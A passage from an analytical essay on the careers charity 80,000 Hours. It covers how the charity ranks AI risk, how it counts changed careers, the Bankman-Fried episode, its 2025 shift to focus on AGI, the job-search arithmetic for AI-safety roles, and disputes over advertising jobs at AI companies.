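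80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016. That year it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes, with huge benefits and new existential risks (*How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*). Its profile of the problem was then mainly about the possibility that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*). These are reasons to think the problem's scale is very large. The forecast about the technology has held up well, but whether more people could make it safe was a judgement call, like the one that decides the invented example.

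The new ranking changed which careers the charity counted as successes. In a random sample of 20 people who had changed their plans by 2013, 12 had moved towards earning to give and three towards reducing existential risk. By 2018, every change that 80,000 Hours scored at 100 points or more involved either global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building effective altruism. Michael Page, a lawyer who was earning to give, changed course after reading the charity's article on talent gaps. He became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the charity's parent organisation, and later an adviser on AI policy at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had led him to move into direct work two years earlier than he otherwise would have.

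Some readers thought 80,000 Hours cared about little besides AI risk. In early 2020, a staff member polled several highly engaged effective altruists on how much the charity valued AI careers relative to other longtermist work. Their estimates were two to five times higher than the staff's own.

### The shortage of jobs

By 2018 the charity was telling readers that its priority problems lacked skilled people more than money. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted to the EA Forum under a pseudonym in 2019, describes 20 unsuccessful applications for positions in longtermist research, grant-making and movement building. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for one Oxford research programme and 32 for a post in MacAskill's office. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed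 papers. The applicant wrote that the message seemed to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", but acknowledged that nobody had literally said this.

Koehler (2019) replied in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, written in a personal capacity shortly before joining the charity's staff. Koehler explained that a talent gap meant a lack of particular skills, so a generally able person might still not be what an employer needed. Koehler also argued that most people's best roles were outside effective-altruist organisations, which the charity's advice featured too heavily because its staff knew them best. Readers were urged to look for the best option on a "personal list" of careers open to them, instead of imagining a "big list" of all careers from best to worst.

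Michael Plant objected in the comments that if 80,000 Hours can say which careers do more good, there is a big list. Koehler answered that the charity could usefully suggest careers for a particular group of readers to consider without ranking all careers for everyone. Koehler's answer gives rejected applicants a good reason not to think less of themselves, but it is less helpful to someone deciding where to apply because, as Koehler concedes, working out what is on one's personal list is really hard.

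The problem framework has the same difficulty. It estimates what an extra worker would achieve, but a graduate can only decide to apply. Where strong candidates outnumber posts, a successful applicant may be very easy to replace. A field can be short of both people and jobs, because new recruits take up the time of senior staff. 80,000 Hours admits it gave this too little thought when it reported how much organisations valued their recent hires. It also says it should have made clearer that there were high-impact jobs elsewhere, and it added many more of them to its job board. Five years later, *Thank You For Your Time*, a 2024 study of people looking for such work, still described demand for "high impact" jobs as outstripping supply.

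### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counted 107 significant plan changes by December 2013. To qualify, a person had to change their probability of pursuing some cause, mission or next step by at least 20 percentage points and credit 80,000 Hours for the change, and staff had to find the story plausible. A reader whose chance of going to medical school rose from 55% to 75% could count, even though they might well have gone anyway.

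Fifty-eight of the 107 cases came from an open survey that 80,000 Hours advertised through its blog, newsletter, social media and individual emails. Of the 206 people who responded, 66 said the charity had caused them to change their plans significantly. The other cases came from an evaluation of its coaching, an earlier blog post and the staff's own knowledge. Staff wrote up ten random cases and checked the accounts with the people concerned. About a quarter of the 107 people knew the staff personally. The charity thought it was more likely to have overstated its influence than understated it.

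The most concrete result was in donations. Thirty-nine of the 107 were pursuing earning to give. They had already donated £200,000 and attributed £70,000 of it to 80,000 Hours, less than the charity's total costs of about £370,000, which included the value of its staff's time. They expected to give another £2.5 million within three years and attributed £700,000 of that to the charity.

Later the charity gave each plan change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on the counterfactual impact it expected from its own contribution. It found the changes through online surveys and by asking people it had advised. For the largest changes, 80,000 Hours interviewed the person and usually asked relevant organisations and donors how valuable the change was.

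| Points for each change | Changes recorded in 2017 | Changes recorded in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 487 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

After adjustments for earlier ratings, the total fell from 2,211 points in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, mainly because 2018 had no 1,000-point change. Without the one in 2017, the total would have risen by about 30%. The charity had also removed several prominent requests to fill in its survey, which reduced the number of 1-point changes. It had probably become stricter about what earned 10 points, and it was without one of its advisers for over six months. A single career supplied more than 40% of the points for 2017, so the fall and the earlier rise are both weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

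The points were also too high. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people who had made the largest career changes what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and several gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the charity's impact on the changes it tracked was half what the 2018 evaluation had claimed.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how to share credit. The charity gives the example of Sally, whose change of career is worth 50 units of good. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed help from both groups to make the change, each can claim all 50 units as its counterfactual impact, but if help from either one would have been enough, neither can claim any.

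In the 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the effective-altruist resource that had most influenced their careers, while 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. Respondents judged the influence for themselves, and the sample was far from random. 80,000 Hours recruited them through its newsletter, podcast and website, advertisements, and Reddit. It also wrote to people it had advised, people it had turned down for advice, and people who had said it helped them get a job. A figure as high as 61% might be expected from a group that included so many people the charity had helped.

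In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours cited 142 people it knew had found a job, grant or volunteer project through its job board in 2024, though some would presumably have seen the same opening elsewhere. It also cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents mentioned the charity as important to their getting involved in effective altruism. About 34% listed it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. The survey covers people in the movement, so it misses anyone the advice put off.

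The charity had also run 491 searches for employers since 2023, and knew of 24 placements where its list of candidates had made some difference. In 15 cases from 2025, it judged that the role would probably have gone unfilled, because the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied. Of the four measurements, these 15 cases are the best evidence, because they depend on facts about the recruitment rather than only on a user's opinion of what changed their mind. The review includes a warning that a longer version would have been framed less positively.

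Even a perfect count of changed careers would not show how much good the changes did. Someone who leaves medicine for AI policy cannot observe how their medical career would have gone, or how their new employer would have managed without them. The points also depend on the charity's own ranking of problems. A move into AI safety scores highly because 80,000 Hours considers the problem very important, so a high total is not evidence that the ranking is right.

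A randomised trial could answer part of the question, and the charity raised the idea of one for its coaching in its 2013 review. In 2018 more than 3,800 people joined the waiting list for one-to-one advice and the charity advised 217. If it had chosen by lot among equally promising applicants, it could have compared the later careers of those it advised with those of the rest. But a trial would measure only the effect on careers, and researchers would still have to work out how those careers affected other people.

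Some plan changes may do harm. In a call before 2019, an adviser was too optimistic about the risks of certain biological research. The person they advised published some of this research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help others develop dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours began recording negative plan changes only in 2018, and had found five by the end of that year.

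### Sam Bankman-Fried

In its analysis of the 107 plan changes, 80,000 Hours had wondered whether one or two people might go on to have an extreme impact, for example by donating tens of millions of pounds. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to be a donor on that scale. He gave money to the charity, which presented him on its website as a positive example of earning to give and interviewed him on its podcast. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

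MacAskill's defence of earning to give excluded reprehensible careers, so it did not cover fraud, and there is no reason to think someone else would have defrauded the same customers. The case is a stronger objection to how 80,000 Hours identified its successes. In 2018, one of its descriptions of a 100-point change was earning to give with a realistic prospect of over $1 million a year, while planning to donate to a longtermist fund. It did not mention how the person would make the money. The charity also expected most of its impact to come from a small number of people, so it was important to know whether any of them were doing serious harm.

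80,000 Hours says it deeply regrets featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently. It removed most references to him, kept the podcast page and his profile with notes about the collapse, and changed how it vets such stories. The second edition of its career guide, published in 2023, has more on avoiding harm and uses him as a cautionary tale about earning to give. Because of the collapse, the charity's chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, and did not return. 80,000 Hours had no permanent head until January 2024, and separated from Effective Ventures in April 2025.

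## Since 2025: choosing a career when AI may soon transform work

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The charity had ranked AI risk first since 2016 but had kept researching other problems. It now thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and those who started soon might influence laws and norms before these were settled.

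The charity stopped writing new articles on topics unrelated to AI and gave up nearly all research into careers in other fields. Its old articles stayed online, and it went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement (2025), its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, wrote that he expected about 80% of podcast episodes to concern AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The job board still listed some jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change but applied stricter standards to them. One-to-one advice changed little, because the advisers already spoke mainly to people interested in AI.

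One piece of evidence for the 2030 date was a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the predicted arrival of AGI had moved in three years from the late 2050s to 2030. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that an AI could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests and assembling a model car, without being able to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the charity had cited it mainly to show how far forecasts had shifted.

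In early 2026 the charity replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". A note to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Todd sounded more urgent that May in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the charity's podcast. Forecasters he trusted had told him there was a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. These figures are for a different event from the arrival of AGI, but Todd thinks automating AI research could compress five years of progress into one.

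### Objections to the change

The most popular objection came from a commenter called Rockwell, who would have preferred a separate organisation for AI careers. Rockwell argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation for advice across many causes, and that smaller groups could not replace it quickly. Cody Fenwick replied for the charity that it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and that the website did not convey how urgent the charity considered the problem. Koehler, by now on the charity's staff, added that a new site would need time to find an audience.

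Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, thought the change might fail even by the charity's own standard. Barbe had discovered effective altruism through the general careers advice, would have skipped a site about AI, and now gave more to AI work than to anything else. He warned that a narrow focus on AI could cut the supply of people doing good effectively, including donors, by 13.5%. The charity accepted that its audience might shrink, but hoped to attract older people and others who would be motivated by urgency. In its reply to Barbe, it did not estimate how many new readers it might gain.

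Student organisers doubted whether they could trust the charity to advise students on every cause. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a group at the University of Chicago, had already felt uneasy about recommending its advisers for this, and expected to stop. Neel Nanda answered that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better for students to know. This seems right, and the change makes the charity more candid, but students still need somewhere else to get advice on other causes. The charity suggested Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, which are both much smaller.

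*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the change as part of a wider trend of people accepting effective altruism's conclusion that AI matters most and dropping the rest. Koehler replied that anyone trying to do good has to aim at a nearer goal. That is true, but a nearer goal needs checking from time to time, and a charity that no longer researches other careers will be slower to notice if one of them becomes the better choice.

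Two commenters asked what would make the charity reverse course. One proposed a public commitment to return to a broader approach if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models failed a stated test by 2030. The other asked when the charity would identify its warning signs, and how likely it thought it was to be wrong. Neither had received an answer two weeks after the announcement. 80,000 Hours still says only that it plans to identify such signs and will have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach. A stated condition would help outsiders judge decisions like the one in 2026, when the charity moved its forecast back but kept its strategy. That decision may well have been correct, since AGI in 2033 would still be soon, but nobody outside the charity can tell how much further the forecast would have to move for the strategy to change.

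Koehler openly acknowledged the risk to the charity's reputation. Koehler said that if AI progress turned out to be slow, the charity would probably have less impact and the world would be better off, but that it would still have been good to state the charity's views.

### How many hours are left

The original arithmetic assumed a career of 80,000 hours, so a 1% improvement could justify 800 hours of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, someone starting in December 2026 has about 8,000 working hours before the end of 2030 and 18,000 before the end of 2035. If only the first 8,000 hours counted, a 10% improvement would be needed to make up for 800 hours of thought, or about 11% if the thinking used up some of those 8,000 hours. If the first 18,000 hours counted and the thinking used up none of them, the improvement needed would be about 4.4%.

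Nobody knows which of these totals applies. Suppose a graduate with forty working years ahead sees a 25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, a 35% chance that it arrives in the following five years, and a 40% chance that it arrives so late that the whole career counts. These probabilities are invented, though they fit the charity's ranking of the two periods. The expected total is about 40,000 hours, most of which comes from the scenario where AGI arrives late. Spending 800 hours on the choice would then have to improve the career by 2% to be worthwhile. A person of sixty who plans to retire in 2031 has about 8,000 hours left on any forecast.

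An hour of work may also matter far more in 2027 than in 2040 if people can influence how AGI turns out only in the few years before it arrives. That would make it more important to choose a career both well and quickly, which favors thinking hard for a few weeks over taking a year off to reflect.

Todd's new edition of the career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026 with two added chapters on AI. In the interview with Qureshi, he set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. He contrasted a new graduate with a senior government official, who already has influence and could use it now.

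The table uses illustrative figures to show the difference between them. It measures good in years of a person's present output and assumes that the person does no good during two years of training.

| Working years left | Act now | Train first, output doubles | Train first, output rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 14 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 76 | 41.8 |

A graduate whose output would double after training breaks even with four years left and gains if there is more time. An official who would improve by only 10% needs 22 years to break even. Short timelines therefore count more clearly against training for the official than for the graduate. A graduate who can find a shorter course or learn on the job avoids much of the trade-off between training and working now.

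The count of 8,000 hours is also based on the assumption that work stops mattering when AGI arrives, but Todd doubts that jobs will disappear that abruptly. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist would have a sixth of the day free, enough to see a fifth more patients, and hospitals might want more radiologists. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to open, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years until people began banking on their phones. Todd expects many jobs to follow this pattern, with pay rising while automation is partial and falling once it is complete.

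He therefore advises people to learn skills that AI will be slow to replace or that become more useful alongside it, such as management, social skills and judgement in messy situations. A student who could become a consultant should look for a white-collar job that uses these skills before retraining as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large. This advice is sensible for earning a living but less reassuring about impact, since a person could remain well paid long after the decisions about AGI had been made.

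### Moving into AI safety within months

Todd thinks people without a background in AI can find useful work on its risks in a couple of months. He recommends doing some essential reading and a short course, then asking people at the organisations they hope to join what would make them strong candidates, applying widely, and completing a project to show employers. He stresses that much of the work is not technical. When the charity surveys organisations about their worst shortages, many name operations, which includes management, accounting and recruitment. Others need people in communications and policy.

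For someone seeking a job in AI safety, the chance of finding one matters more than how quickly they find it. An economic model posted to the EA Forum in 2025 uses the example of Alice, a senior software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for such a job. Under the model, she should try if the value of success, multiplied by its probability, exceeds what the search costs her.

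To use simpler figures than the model's, suppose the search costs Alice $50,000, and she would value the new job at $50,000 a year more than her present one, counting the good she would do as well as her pay and donations. Over ten years the job is worth an extra $500,000 to her, so the search is rational even if she has only a 10% chance of getting it. If she thinks the work will matter only until the end of 2030, she has three and a half years left after the search and needs a 29% chance. Short timelines make a move more urgent, but they also leave less time to recover its cost, so she needs a better chance of success unless each year of the work is worth correspondingly more.

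For the field as a whole, the calculation leaves out Alice's salary, which is a transfer from someone else, and her satisfaction with the job. It counts the benefit to employers of choosing from one more candidate, minus the donations Alice stops making while she looks. In the model, her lost donations amount to $18,000 a year, whereas one more application costs her only about $690. In one version, the field benefits most from having about 11,600 applicants, but individuals still find it worth applying until there are more than 178,000. With a fixed number of jobs, the best success rate for the field is therefore about fifteen times the lowest rate that individuals would accept.

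These totals depend on how much applicants differ, which nobody has measured. Competition also reduces Alice's counterfactual impact. Suppose 670 people apply for a job and the best one gets it. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which the best candidates are ahead but not by an extreme margin, the winner will do on average about seven times as much good as a typical applicant. The runner-up would have done about six times as much, so only about a seventh of the winner's impact is counterfactual. If a few applicants are extraordinary (a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 2), the winner is on average twice as good as the runner-up, and half of the winner's impact is counterfactual however many people apply. The Pareto distribution better fits 80,000 Hours' belief that the top performers in a field are far better than the rest. Both calculations assume that employers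 can tell who is best.

A set of interviews on the EA Forum covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Another hiring manager routinely found at least twenty candidates who seemed ready to do the job. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. Seven of the professionals had come to feel they could not keep trying, while three had obtained transition grants or paid fellowships. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article about problems in hiring, so they were probably more frustrated than a random sample would be.

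For its *Half-year update* on late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements from its job board. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates, though the number of weaker applicants had also grown. The survey counted people who found work but not those who tried, so someone in Alice's position can't use it to estimate the odds of finding a job.

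In a reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, the job board's manager repeats Koehler's 2019 point that able applicants may lack the particular skills a job requires, and adds that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. That shortage supports Todd's claim about operations, since a good manager lets an organisation hire more people. It also means that a generalist may wait a long time for a job. One organisation in the forum interviews also found that candidates with impressive operational experience did surprisingly poorly in work trials.

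In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill argues that an additional person is generally more valuable in other neglected areas connected with AI than in technical safety or safety-related governance. Todd's examples of such areas include the concentration of power, the possible sentience of AI systems, and the governance of space. Fewer people compete for this work, but fewer employers offer it, and a newcomer may have to start a project instead of joining one.

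Alice can do most of what Todd recommends before she resigns. She can read, take an evening course, and apply for several jobs or a transition grant. If employers show no interest, she has still learned something about her chances, at a cost of much less than $50,000, and has kept donating in the meantime.

### Working for an AI company

Some of the best-known jobs in AI safety are at the companies building the most powerful systems. In February 2024, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff wrote that even a job unrelated to safety at one of these companies could be the best step for some readers because of the career capital they would gain. In July, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that the charity should stop sending people to OpenAI. Raemon accused the company of being manipulative and reckless and of neglecting serious safety work, and also opposed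 listing jobs at Anthropic, though with less confidence.

The board's manager agreed with much of this and had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but said a listing was not an endorsement. The board existed to help people find work on important problems or build career capital, sometimes at organisations whose mission the charity disagreed with. The board had recently limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

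Critics replied that a company can give someone a safety title without giving them any influence. They accepted that some people should take these jobs, but only people with more skill and knowledge of the field than a public job board can select for. Readers may also mistake a listing for an endorsement. In an earlier poll of 140 Twitter users, 55% had not known that the board included jobs meant only to build career capital, and thought this was important. The critic who ran the poll was largely satisfied with changes the charity made in 2023, but called the board misleading again in August 2026.

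Raemon and the charity were partly answering different questions. A security engineer who keeps a dangerous model from being stolen may do a great deal of good at a company that behaves badly, but that doesn't mean the charity should advertise the post to everyone who visits its website. 80,000 Hours warns that people at AI companies can accidentally do a lot of harm, and that such work is good only for those who stay firmly committed to helping. An adviser can discuss that condition with a candidate, whereas nobody checks whether the readers of a job listing meet it.

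Joe Carlsmith is the kind of candidate for whom the critics were prepared to make an exception. He spent nearly seven years at Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. The strongest argument for such a move is that hardly anyone outside a company can do this work on a leading model. But the work also improves the company's product, and a respected writer on AI risk lends the company some credibility by joining it.

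Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thinks the companies hire people to gain this credibility. Commenting on the 80,000 Hours announcement, he argued that the charity had done much harm by encouraging young people to reform AI companies from within. The companies, he said, had hired them and talked about risk but kept racing towards AGI. He saw no credible way to build AGI safely in the time available, and wanted the charity to campaign for a halt. Koehler was less pessimistic about safety and more pessimistic about stopping such a profitable technology, but said the charity's new focus included working out how a pause could succeed.

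Miller is right that the companies have not slowed down, which is evidence against the hope that safety-minded staff would restrain them. The staff may still have made the systems safer, however. The disagreement about a halt matters more. If Koehler is right that the companies will build AGI anyway, people inside them can still affect how it behaves, but if political pressure could stop the companies, those people might do more good by adding to it from outside.

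By November 2026 the argument had reached the general press. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes effective altruism as a movement with close ties to the leading AI companies that is accused of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Many people consider Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. Ten days later, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and he called on humanists to take the lead.

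Williams's charge is about the whole movement, so defending one person's job does not answer it. The public quarrel over the job board counts somewhat against the charge, because members of the movement criticised OpenAI by name and the charity had narrowed its listings. But the charity kept listing the company's safety jobs, and the movement's members have friends, salaries and perhaps shares at AI companies, which gives them reasons to prefer reforming those companies to stopping them. Carlsmith's new job could be the best use of his time and still make it harder for his former colleagues to oppose his employer. A careers adviser who assesses each move separately would miss this effect on colleagues.
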